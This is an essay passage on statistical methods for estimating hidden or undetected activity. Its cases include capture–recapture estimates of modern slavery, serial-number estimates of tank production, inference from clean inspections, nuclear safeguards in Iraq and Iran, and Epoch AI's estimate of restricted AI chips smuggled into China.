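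The National Academies' *Administrative Data on Undocumented Migration Across U.S. Borders* concludes that apprehension records alone can't give a reliable estimate of how many people get in, and that the extra assumptions needed are hard to check. The Department of Homeland Security has tried to fill the gap with a survey in which El Colegio de la Frontera Norte, a Mexican research institute, asks people whom the United States has returned whether they plan to cross again within seven days, within 90 days and so on. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation, used the answers to build a statistical model that predicts whether someone will give up, based on characteristics such as age, sex and birthplace. IDA (2015) describes how to combine these predictions with apprehension records. The department then applies the predictions to Mexicans in its own files.

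According to GAO's *Reporting on Border Security Metrics Could Be Improved* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security estimated that 71 percent of the people it apprehended in fiscal year 2020 gave up trying to cross. It estimated the apprehension rate at 66 percent, with a range of 60 to 74 percent. If the other 29 percent tried again and agents caught 66 percent of them, agents re-apprehended about 19 percent of the people they had returned. If 61 percent had given up, the same 19 percent would imply an apprehension rate of 49 percent.

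The estimate is sensitive to small changes in how the survey data are handled. When the department made one for its 2021 report, the estimated share who gave up fell by 1 to 3 percentage points and the apprehension rate by up to 7.

GAO also found that the model used only about 20 percent of southwest border apprehensions in recent years, mainly because it leaves out everyone who isn't Mexican, along with people who have asked for asylum. These exclusions mattered less when most migrants were Mexican men looking for work. But apprehensions of Hondurans rose from about 33,000 in the 2015 fiscal year to about 142,000 in 2021, and Hondurans may make different choices after a failed attempt. The range of 60 to 74 percent covers sampling and prediction error, but not the possibility that people in the excluded 80 percent of apprehensions behave differently.

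The model dates from 2016 and was fitted to surveys from 2002 to 2015. The department fed in newer data each year but never checked whether its predictions were still accurate. The pandemic stopped the survey for part of 2020 and all of 2021, so the department could not produce an estimate for 2021. Customs and Border Protection has been developing a replacement that combines a simulation with data from sensors along the border. It would rely less on assumptions about who crosses, though sensors also miss some crossings.

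Even a simple trend in repeat apprehensions can mislead. From 2008 to 2012, Border Patrol introduced new penalties for Mexicans it caught. *Deterring Illegal Entry* uses the staggered introduction to estimate that the penalties cut the share of men caught again within 18 months by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points, from 24.2 percent. An analyst who assumed that as many people were trying again as before would have concluded that the apprehension rate had dropped by 19 to 25 percent. The study suggests that fewer men were trying to cross again.

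For its official repeat rate, Customs and Border Protection counts as repeat crossers only people it apprehends more than once within the same fiscal year, according to USAFacts' *Border recidivism*. Someone caught in late September and again in early October therefore doesn't count.

### How three lists help

An analyst with only two lists has to assume that they are independent. A third list lets the analyst estimate how strongly the first two are related.

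Suppose 100 victims are on a government list. The police and a charity both know 20 of them, only the police know another 20, only the charity knows another 20, and neither knows the other 40. The charity knows half of the victims known to the police but only a third of the rest, so the police and charity lists overlap more than they would by chance. Statisticians measure this with the odds ratio, which here is 20 × 40 / (20 × 20) = 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two lists were independent.

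Among victims who are not on the government list, both the police and the charity know 30, only the police know 120 and only the charity knows 100. The number to be estimated, x, is the number of victims on none of the lists. If the odds ratio is also 2 among victims who are not on the government list, then 30 × x / (120 × 100) = 2, and x is 800. Treating the police and charity lists as independent would give an estimate of 400.

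The weak point is the assumption that the odds ratio is the same for people on and off the government list, which statisticians call "no three-way interaction". If the ratio were 4 for people off the list, x would be 1,600. Three lists aren't enough to test the assumption, because calculating the ratio for people off the government list requires knowing x. The assumption has become the main issue in a dispute over how many people live in slavery in Britain.

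### Modern slavery in the UK

In 2013, the UK's National Crime Agency counted 2,744 potential victims of human trafficking. In *Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2014) estimated how many more there were using *multiple systems estimation*, which is capture–recapture with several lists. Silverman was chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, and his estimate became part of the government's strategy for the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

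He sorted the cases into five lists according to who had reported them: local authorities, non-governmental organisations, the police and National Crime Agency, other government bodies, and the public. Analysts can observe the 31 possible combinations of lists a person can be on, but they can't observe people who are on none. His model predicts the number of people in each combination by multiplying a base number by a factor for each list in the combination and a factor for each pair of those lists. No factors apply to people on no list, so the base number is the estimate of unknown victims.

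The model can have up to ten pair factors. Silverman started with none and added them one at a time if they improved the fit enough, which gave him six. He included no three-way interactions. He estimated 11,313 victims, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 9,918 to 13,046, which he rounded to between 10,000 and 13,000. If that range is right, the authorities knew of 20 to 30 percent of victims.

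Some of the pair factors make sense. People known to local authorities were more likely than others to be known to the police, perhaps because the two refer cases to each other. People known to non-governmental organisations were less likely to be known to government bodies, and Silverman suggests that some organisations may be reluctant to share information. He called the results tentative and noted that unmatched duplicates could make the total slightly too high. The data are also thin. Of the 2,744 people, 2,523 were on only one list, so the estimate of some 8,600 unknown victims comes from the pattern of overlaps among the other 221.

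Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, argue that the interval is far too narrow because the calculation ignores uncertainty about which pair factors to include. When they kept all ten, the estimate barely changed, to 11,233, but the interval widened to between 6,155 and 20,761.

They also tested the procedure on 10,000 simulated data sets in which the true number of unknown victims was 8,432. The 95 percent intervals contained the true number 94.4 percent of the time with all ten pair factors, but 39.1 percent of the time with Silverman's way of choosing factors, which gave an average estimate of 12,193.

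Including three-way interactions made an even larger difference. Whitehead and colleagues started with every two-way and three-way interaction, removed those that contributed least, and estimated a total of 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485. This is half of Silverman's estimate, and the intervals don't overlap. The usual measures of model quality don't settle which model is better, because the new model scores better on one and Silverman's scores better on another. Two studies of the number of victims in the Netherlands in 2014 also disagreed, with estimates of 17,812 and 7,840 and intervals that don't overlap.

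Several researchers who had worked on such estimates defended them in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). Whitehead and colleagues report some of their arguments in *Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (2020). The defenders argued that the simulation should have set the four pair factors that Silverman had left out to 1, which would make those pairs of lists independent and test the procedure in the situation that suits it best. Whitehead and colleagues reply that the procedure should work whatever the truth is, which is surely right when nobody knows the truth. The defenders also warned that the criticism would disqualify the whole field of statistical modelling. That seems exaggerated, because most models don't have to estimate how many people are missing from the data.

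Defenders of the method have made progress on the narrow intervals. Silverman later repeated the choice of factors on resampled data and obtained an interval of 9,300 to 14,300. In the one published simulation of this correction, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the truth about 90 percent of the time, much better than 39 percent. The correction does not address three-way interactions. Silverman also accepts, in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers and that other fitting methods may select one of them.

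Binette and Steorts state that every such estimate needs a rule connecting the chance of being on no list with the chances of being on the combinations of lists that analysts can see, and that the observed data cannot show whether the rule is correct. More lists allow a more flexible rule, but analysts still have to choose one.

One proposed test applies the methods to parts of the data where the answer is known. Silverman's table allows a simple version of this test. The police and National Crime Agency list contains 1,169 people. Non-governmental organisations also knew of 68 of them, government bodies knew of 81, and both knew of 5. The two-list formula gives 68 × 81 / 5, or about 1,102, which is close to 1,169. But if we replace government bodies with local authorities, who knew of 21 of the 1,169, the overlap is two people and the estimate falls to 714. Pairing local authorities with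 government bodies gives an overlap of one person and an estimate of 1,701. The first result therefore seems at least partly due to luck, and a method that did well on the police list could still fail for people whom no agency had found.

In March 2020, the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the 2014 exercise, citing changes in the data sources and problems with the statistical model. Whitehead and colleagues suggest tracking the number of known victims instead, allowing for known changes in detection. That number is easier to understand, but like seizure counts, it can rise because agencies look harder, and it can't replace an estimate of the total.

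For 2013, a range of about 6,000 to 21,000 victims summarizes the evidence more fairly than 10,000 to 13,000, and the true number could be lower still if there were three-way interactions. Even so, there were probably at least twice as many victims as the authorities had found, which is useful to a government deciding whether to look for more.

### Serial numbers

During the Second World War, Allied statisticians used the serial numbers on captured and destroyed German tanks to estimate how many Germany was building. If a manufacturer numbers its tanks consecutively from 1, a captured tank with the number 60 shows that it has built at least 60, even if nobody has seen the other 59.

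Suppose soldiers capture five tanks, numbered 14, 27, 41, 58 and 60. Below 60 there are 55 numbers that they haven't captured, spread over five gaps, so the average gap is 11. If the gap above 60 is also about 11, the total is 71. With k captured tanks and a highest number of m:

N = m + m / k − 1 = 60 + 60 / 5 − 1 = 71

An estimate from only five captured tanks is imprecise. The total can't be below 60, but it could be as high as about 107 before the chance of seeing a highest serial number of 60 or less fell below the usual 5 percent cutoff. With 50 captured tanks, the average gap between serial numbers would be much smaller and the estimate much more precise.

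Germany's wartime records later allowed a comparison. The figures are tanks built per month:

| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional intelligence estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The intelligence estimates were four to eight times the true figures. The serial-number estimates were 39 percent too high in the first month, then 10 and 4 percent too low in the next two.

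Estimating production from captured serial numbers doesn't require a detection rate. The captured numbers must be a fair sample of all the numbers, which they aren't if the newest tanks are still in training areas far from the front. The method also fails if the manufacturer skips numbers or assigns them at random, as a manufacturer that knew about the method could easily do. Because the method estimates how many items were made, an analyst could use it to estimate how many were smuggled only if the smuggled goods had their own number sequence.

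### People nobody could have caught

Van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of a man whose illegal gun is safely buried at home. Police have no chance of catching him with it, and repeat arrests of other owners can't reveal that he exists. Their figure of 62,722 therefore estimates only the gun owners whom police could have caught. They argue that it is still useful because a gun hidden that well threatens nobody. That may be true of a buried gun, but it isn't true of a domestic servant whose employer never lets her leave the house, because theabuse itself keeps her from being found.

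In the example with the police and the charity, the formula gave 1,000 victims. If there were another 5,000 whom neither organisation could ever find, both lists and their overlap would be the same, and so would the estimate. Similar estimates miss migrants who cross where agents never patrol and tanks from a secret factory with its own numbering. Detection-controlled estimation also misses violations that no inspector can find, and overlapping lists of data centers would miss any that none of the compilers could discover.

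Chao's formula is less affected because it estimates only a minimum. "At least 120" stays true even if thousands more people have no chance of being caught. Methods that estimate the whole total would come out too low, and collecting more data of the same kind would make the wrong figure look more precise. If the police and the charity doubled their efforts in the places they already search, the confidence interval would narrow around 1,000 and still leave out the 5,000 others.

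## What does it show when inspectors find nothing?

Every method so far starts from detected cases. For rare, large and carefully hidden projects, such as a secret uranium enrichment plant, there are often none. Finding nothing still limits how common violations can be, provided inspectors chose at random what to check.

If a share p of all containers holds contraband, the chance that n independent random checks all find nothing is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

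(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Customs officers who open 300 random containers and find nothing can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of containers hold contraband. This limit comes from the *rule of three*, which divides 3 by the number of clean checks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a new operation, but only after more than 30 cases, because it is less accurate for small samples. After ten clean checks, for example, it gives a limit of 30 percent, while the exact figure is 26 percent.

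At a port that handles 100,000 containers, 1 percent is 1,000 containers, so there could be a lot of smuggling even when 300 checks find nothing. The limit is higher if officers miss some contraband. If they notice it in only 60 percent of the opened containers that hold it, the limit becomes 3 / (0.6 × 300), or 1.7 percent.

An upper limit is also a poor guide to where contraband is most common. Suppose officers make 30 random checks at one port and find nothing, while at another they make 1,000 checks and find contraband in 50 containers. The upper limits are about 10 percent for the first port and 6 percent for the second. A customs service that assigned staff by upper limit would send them to the first port, even though officers had found no contraband there. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) contains a general warning that such cautious limits can backfire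 when people use them in later decisions.

Its recommended alternative is a Bayesian estimate that uses whatever else is known about the port. An analyst who claims to know nothing else still has to choose a starting assumption, because there are several ways to express ignorance. After 300 clean checks, two standard choices give average estimates of 0.33 and 0.17 percent.

### Checking a list of sites

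A monitoring authority may want to know whether even one site is breaking the rules. If it inspects n of N sites at random, it misses any particular violator with probability 1 − n/N. With d violators, the chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − (1 − n/N)^d

The formula is exact for one violator. For more, it is slightly too low, because inspectors don't visit the same site twice.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the researchers Pilz and Heim that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. If an authority has a list of 1,325 data centers, one of which is in violation, and inspectors visit 100 of them, they have a 7.5 percent chance of finding the site in violation.

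| Violators among 1,325 sites | Chance that 100 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 1,259 |
| 5 | 32% | about 600 |
| 10 | 54% | about 340 |
| 40 | 96% | about 100 |

The last row agrees with the rule of three, since 3/100 of 1,325 is about 40. A hundred clean inspections are therefore good evidence against widespread cheating but almost none against a single secret project. If one project is enough to do the damage, the authority has to inspect nearly every site or get tips about where to look.

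Even 1,325 perfect inspections cannot find a violation at a site that isn't on the list. Suppose the authority thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a secret project exists, and that such a project would be off the list in three cases out of four. If it inspects every listed site and finds nothing, the probability of a secret project falls only to about 16 percent. The list is even less useful if the people under inspection wrote it.

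### What remains after a clean search

That last figure comes from Bayes' rule, which also applies to searches that don't rely on a list. Let π be the probability of a secret project before the search, and q the probability that the search would find the project if there were one. After a search that finds nothing:

P(project exists) = π(1 − q) / (π(1 − q) + 1 − π)

If there is a 20 percent chance that a project exists, and inspectors have a 70 percent chance of finding one that does, they will miss a project in 6 cases out of 100. In another 80 cases there is no project. Inspectors therefore find nothing in 86 cases, and a project exists in 6 of those, or about 7 percent.

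The table shows how the answer changes with the two inputs:

| Probability before the search | q = 30% | q = 50% | q = 70% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 15% | 11% | 7% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 41% | 33% | 23% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 73% | 47% |

If the search was only 30 percent likely to succeed, the 7 percent becomes 15 percent, so the search changed little. The estimate of q has to come from tests with planted items or from past projects that came to light in other ways, because the empty search itself can't provide it.

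Several clean searches are much more convincing than one, but only if the methods would miss a project for different reasons. Three independent methods, each with a 70 percent chance of detecting a project, would all miss it 2.7 percent of the time. If the probability that a project exists was 20 percent before the searches, three clean results would lower it to 0.7 percent.

Now suppose that a fifth of possible projects are invisible to all three methods, perhaps because they are deep underground, and that each method finds 87.5 percent of the rest. Each method still finds 70 percent of all projects. But the three together miss 20.2 percent, and the probability that a project exists after three clean searches is 4.8 percent, seven times as high as before. A hundred more searches with the same blind spot would not bring it below 4.76 percent.

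### Silent beacons

Searchers ran into a shared failure of this kind after Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The plane carried two recorders, each with a beacon meant to emit sound under water. Two ships listened along the intended flight path until the batteries had probably run out, and heard nothing. Teams with sonar then searched other areas in 2009 and 2010, including a rectangle that oceanographers had described as a 95 percent confidence zone, and didn't find the wreck.

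*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how analysts mapped the wreck's likely location for French investigators after earlier searches had failed. The analysts represented the possible locations by 75,000 weighted points. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight of every point by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. An area that searchers had covered well became less likely, but its probability did not drop to zero. In April 2011, a team using the map found the wreck after a week of searching.

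Search ships had apparently passed over the wreck of Air France Flight 447 two years before it was found. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the plane's beacons had failed, and that a team that treated the area as already searched would never have found the plane. The analysts replied in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) that the best approach would have been to use a joint probability for the wreck's location and the state of the beacons.

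Here is a joint calculation with invented numbers. Suppose the wreck has a 50 percent chance of being in the area the ships covered, the beacons have an 80 percent chance of working, and the ships would have a 95 percent chance of hearing working beacons in that area. If the ships hear nothing, the chance that the wreck is in the area falls to 19 percent. An analyst who assumed the beacons worked would have put it at 5 percent. The silence also raises the chance that the beacons are broken from 20 percent to 32 percent. Similarly, an agency whose sensors keep finding nothing should become somewhat more doubtful of the sensors.

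Searching for a wrecked plane is easier in two respects than searching for covert activity. The plane certainly crashed somewhere, and nobody chose the crash site to evade the searchers.

### An opponent who chooses where to hide

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an *inspection game* as a mathematical model of an inspector and someone who may want to break the rules, each planning around the other. The main result is that both usually have to randomise, because violators exploit predictable inspections but get caught if they always hide things in the same place.

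Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, study a hide-and-seek game in which police search warehouses for illegal goods, and the chance that a search succeeds differs between warehouses. The simplest case has a tidy warehouse, a cluttered warehouse, one crate and time for one search. If police search the warehouse that holds the crate, they find it 90 percent of the time in the tidy one and 30 percent of the time in the cluttered one.

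If the criminals picked a warehouse by tossing a coin, the police should always search the tidy one, and they would find the crate 45 percent of the time. If the criminals noticed, they would put every crate in the cluttered warehouse, and the police would find nothing. The police do best by searching the cluttered warehouse three times out of four. Their chance of success is then 0.25 × 0.9 if the crate is in the tidy warehouse and 0.75 × 0.3 if it is in the cluttered one. Both are 22.5 percent, so the criminals gain nothing by favoring either warehouse. If the criminals also use the cluttered warehouse three times out of four, the police cannot do better than 22.5 percent.

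An agency that tested its officers with crates placed at random could therefore report a detection rate of 45 percent when the true rate against criminals was anywhere from zero to 22.5 percent. The same error can affect the clean search in the Bayesian example. If the 70 percent detection rate averages sites the search always finds with sites it never finds, a builder who knows the difference will choose a site it never finds. The search then cannot succeed, so the probability of a secret project should stay at 20 percent instead of falling to 7 percent.

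This objection doesn't apply to the 7.5 percent chance for the list of data centers. If inspectors pick 100 of the 1,325 sites at random, every listed site is equally likely to be inspected, so a violator can't lower the risk by choosing one over another. Random inspections still don't cover sites outside the list.

Bahamondes and Dahan also limit how much each location can hold, which can help the searcher. If the cluttered warehouse has room for only six of ten crates, the criminals have to put at least four somewhere easier to search. Bigger projects usually have fewer suitable hiding places.

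### Choosing when to cheat

Violators can also choose when to act. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than there are periods, and a violator who can count the visits already made. The inspector detects a violation only by visiting in the period when it happens.

Suppose there are two periods and one visit. A successful violation gains the violator 1 and costs the inspector 1, and getting caught reverses these payoffs. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector visits in the first period with probability one-third. A violator who acts immediately then gains 1 with probability two-thirds and loses 1 with probability one-third, for an average gain of one-third. A violator who waits can cheat safely in the second period if the inspector has already used the visit, and otherwise does better to behave and gains nothing. Waiting also yields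 an average of one-third, so neither plan is better.

The violator's best strategy is to cheat in the first period with probability one-third. If both sides play their best strategies many times, then in every nine games, on average, the inspector catches one violation and misses four, and the other four games have no violation. The inspector therefore finds nothing in eight games out of nine, and half of those eight include a violation. Finding nothing lowers the probability of a violation only from 5 in 9, or 56 percent, before the visit to 50 percent after it.

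The inspector can do better by publicly committing to the random schedule without revealing the dates. In a version of the game where catching a violation harms both sides, von Stengel shows that the other side then obeys the rules as long as the inspector has visits left. A clean record may then mean that inspections are deterring violations. But the deterrence ends with the last visit, which is a reason to keep secret which visit is the last.

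### Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

Observers trusted clean inspections in Iraq too much in one case and too little in another. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the IAEA's system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones in various countries. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) states that the safeguards largely missed an extensive secret program, which came to light in 1991. Iraq had used undeclared sites and bought equipment abroad.

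The inspections had a reasonable chance of finding bomb work at declared sites and almost none of finding it elsewhere. Even if all the inspectors' measurements were correct, anyone who took clean reports as evidence about the whole country was using far too high a value for q in Bayes' rule.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. UN inspectors returned the following month. By the time the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, the inspectors had found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear program. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team, searched the country with far better access. It also found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

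Many officials had attributed the lack of finds to Iraqi deception. The experience of 1991 made this plausible, as did the gap between the weapons Iraq had made and those it could prove it had destroyed. But Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping records that would satisfy inspectors, so bad paperwork could explain the gap as well as hidden weapons could.

An analyst who was 90 percent sure that Iraq had weapons, and who thought inspections had a 70 percent chance of finding them if they existed, should have dropped to 73 percent after the inspectors found nothing. A second, independent search of the same quality that also found nothing would have lowered the figure to 45 percent. Only an analyst who thought the inspections had no chance of finding weapons could consistently have stayed at 90 percent, and that analyst should have said so before the inspectors arrived.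 It was a mistake to count the empty searches as further proof that Iraq was hiding weapons, unless inspectors were more likely to find nothing in a country with weapons than in one without them.

The two errors are related. After missing a real program, intelligence agencies had good reason to raise their estimate of what Iraq could hide. But the inspectors of 2002 and 2003 could visit undeclared sites and follow up tips, so their failure to find anything deserved much more weight than the 1980s reports that found no violations.

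### How nuclear safeguards changed

The discovery of Iraq's program led governments to strengthen the system. North Korea's activities in the early 1990s added to the pressure by showing how hard it was to verify that a state's declaration was complete. The main result was the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection rights in states that accept it. Baker writes that these states must also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear sites. The IAEA also uses its own information and tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspect sites, and it faces a much lower political barrier to inspecting them.

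According to Baker, the strengthened system has had no known major failures. This is another zero count, but it is weak evidence because there have been at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and a successful secret program would not appear in the record. Even if inspectors had detected three attempts out of three, they could still be missing as many as 63 percent of attempts, at the 95 percent confidence level.

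In its yearly conclusions, the IAEA now separates the two questions that people confused before 1991. For some states, it concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, while for others it draws a conclusion only about the material they have declared. The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024.

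Sometimes inspectors have no result because they could not do the work. In a statement to the IAEA's board, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the European Union noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. An analyst should treat those sites as unsearched and leave the earlier probability unchanged.

Iran's earlier nuclear work also shows how long inspectors can go without finding covert activity. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors gained access to three undeclared locations and found uranium particles. The IAEA concluded that the locations had been part of a secret nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had tried to clean them up. The agency still can't determine whether the nuclear material from that program remains outside its safeguards.

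## How many restricted AI chips have been smuggled to China?

Since October 2022, the US government has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it refuses these licences by default, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended the rules to the A800 and H800, slightly slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original rules. It restricted the H20, a much weaker chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and lifted that restriction in July. President Trump has since allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, for a 25 percent fee, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang resigns*.

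Chinese companies still want the chips they can't buy legally, and smugglers supply these mostly through *diversion*, the redirection of legally sold goods to a prohibited destination or user. In a typical scheme, a front company in Southeast Asia buys servers from a legitimate supplier and sends them to China under a false description.

The most detailed estimate of the total is in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 *H100-equivalents* into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent, which US rules generally allow.

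### Chips stopped and chips that got through

Known seizures are far smaller than these figures. In one of the best-documented cases, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling after buying or trying to buy $160.8 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. In KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the US attorney says that officers seized chips worth millions of dollars and kept about $100 million more from leaving the country. In cases involving separate schemes, federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment from warehouses in New Jersey.

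In a Florida case, prosecutors say 400 A100 chips reached China, while officers disrupted two other attempts, one involving ten supercomputers and the other 50 H200 chips. Other plans fail before there is anything to seize. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million through sham buyers in Thailand. A company's compliance checks stopped the deal, and a second order for 500 servers also failed.

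Prosecutors allege that a single scheme, involving the server maker Supermicro, diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. Multiplying the $30 million from New Jersey by the customary ten would put the whole trade at only $300 million. Epoch AI therefore starts from chips that allegedly got through and leaves out attempts known to have failed. To estimate the total, it needs to know what share of successful smuggling is detected, rather than what share of attempts is intercepted.

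### From alleged cases to 530,000

Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and news investigations:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | about 13,000 | about 13,000 |
| Published total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The rows differ slightly from the published totals because of rounding. Supermicro and Megaspeed count for more in the last column because many of their chips were B200s, a newer Nvidia model that Epoch AI treats as about 2.5 H100s.

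Epoch AI's median detection rate is 25 percent. Dividing 282,000 by 0.25 gives about 1.13 million, but Epoch AI's estimate from diversion is only about 530,000 because it doesn't assume that every alleged chip reached China. It counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips. It then reduces the total to allow for inaccurate reports, keeping 80 percent in the median case.

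Taking the middle of each range leaves about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for the other cases, or 191,000 in all. Eighty percent of that is 153,000, and dividing by the 25 percent detection rate gives about 610,000. The remaining gap between this and the estimate of 530,000 probably comes from uncertainty about the smaller cases and from the shape of the ranges. At the same detection rate, the 530,000 estimate implies that about 132,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents arrived.

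The report gives two different ranges for the detection rate. Its main text has a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, while a note has 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent. The model probably used the range in the note. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution (a skewed bell curve with a long right tail), its median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. The square root of 0.10 × 0.60 is 0.245, which matches the note's median, whereas 10 to 80 percent would give 28 percent. The choice of range mainly affects the low end of the estimated total. If 132,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases arrived, the total is 220,000 at a detection rate of 60 percent and 165,000 at 80 percent.

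Epoch AI combines these uncertain inputs using *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value for each input from its assumed range and calculates the total. In one draw, the known cases might account for 150,000 H100-equivalents reaching China and the detection rate might be 20 percent, for a total of 750,000. Another draw might give 120,000 and 40 percent, for a total of 300,000. After thousands of draws, the median is the middle total, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent.

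The simulation shows what the assumptions imply but does not test whether they are correct. If the true detection rate is 5 percent and the simulation draws from a range centred on 25 percent, increasing the number of draws from a thousand to a million will not correct the error.

### Estimating the market from its sellers

Smuggled chips also have to reach buyers inside China, where selling them is legal and sellers can advertise. Epoch AI notes that in 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times nearly 100 stores, claiming to sell restricted chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

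Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 (90 percent interval) and widens the range to 20 to 200 for 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. Annual sales per vendor generally range from 204 to 12,000 chips (95 percent interval), but the model allows much larger sales between April and July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20 and one reseller reportedly sold about $400 million worth of chips.

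If both ranges are lognormal, their medians for 2024 are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, which multiply to roughly 120,000 chips. But a few vendors sell far more than the median, so the mean is about 2,700 per vendor, which would give a total of about 200,000. A typical year would be near 120,000 if all vendors had good and bad years together, and near 200,000 if their sales were unrelated, because large and small vendors would then average out. Epoch AI assumes something in between, with one random shock for the whole market and further variation for each vendor.

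It then adds chips that buyers import themselves instead of buying from vendors. Its median assumption is that vendors handle 82 percent of the trade, so it divides the vendor total by 0.82. The result for 2024 and 2025 together is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The vendor figures may be too high or too low. Vendors can advertise chips they don't have, and if a wholesaler sells 2,000 chips to a retailer who resells them, both may report their sales to journalists, so the total would count those chips twice. But the largest dealers have little reason to advertise or talk to reporters, so the figures may leave out their sales.

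Public purchasing records reveal only a small part of the market. C4ADS, a research organisation, examined Chinese procurement documents from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had obtained at least 56 restricted chips. Some may not have been smuggled, because Chinese firms could stockpile A100s before the 2022 controls.

### What averaging does

Epoch AI combines the two sides by averaging a draw from one with a draw from the other, giving more weight to diversion. Its final median is 660,000. Averaging the draws also raises the median and narrows the interval, as a small example shows.

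Suppose each side is equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million. Each has a median of 500,000. Averaging every possible pair gives nine results:

300,000; 400,000; 400,000; 500,000; 650,000; 650,000; 750,000; 750,000; 1,000,000

The median is now 650,000, because a high draw on either side raises the average more than a low draw lowers it. The extremes are also rarer. Each side alone had a one-in-three chance of giving 1 million, but the average has only a one-in-nine chance of reaching it.

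The two sides share a lot of evidence, which weakens the case for the narrower interval. That interval would be justified if the sides were independent measurements whose errors tended to cancel out. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and both sides rely heavily on the same few news investigations. Epoch AI also can't tell how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 came from the Supermicro scheme. Epoch AI averages the two sides instead of adding them, so using the same chips on both doesn't double the total, but it does make their agreement weaker evidence for the estimate.

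Another way to combine the sides is to treat them as rival estimates and draw each result from only one of them. With lognormal curves fitted to the published intervals and a 60 percent weight on diversion, this gives a median of about 590,000 and an interval of about 190,000 to 1.9 million. The median hardly changes, but the interval is wider at both ends.

Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that smugglers moved more than 300,000 H100-equivalents. Even its own model doesn't support that much confidence, since the model's 90 percent interval starts at 290,000. The diversion-side estimate alone implies about a one-in-five chance that the true figure is below 300,000.

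### Supermicro and Megaspeed

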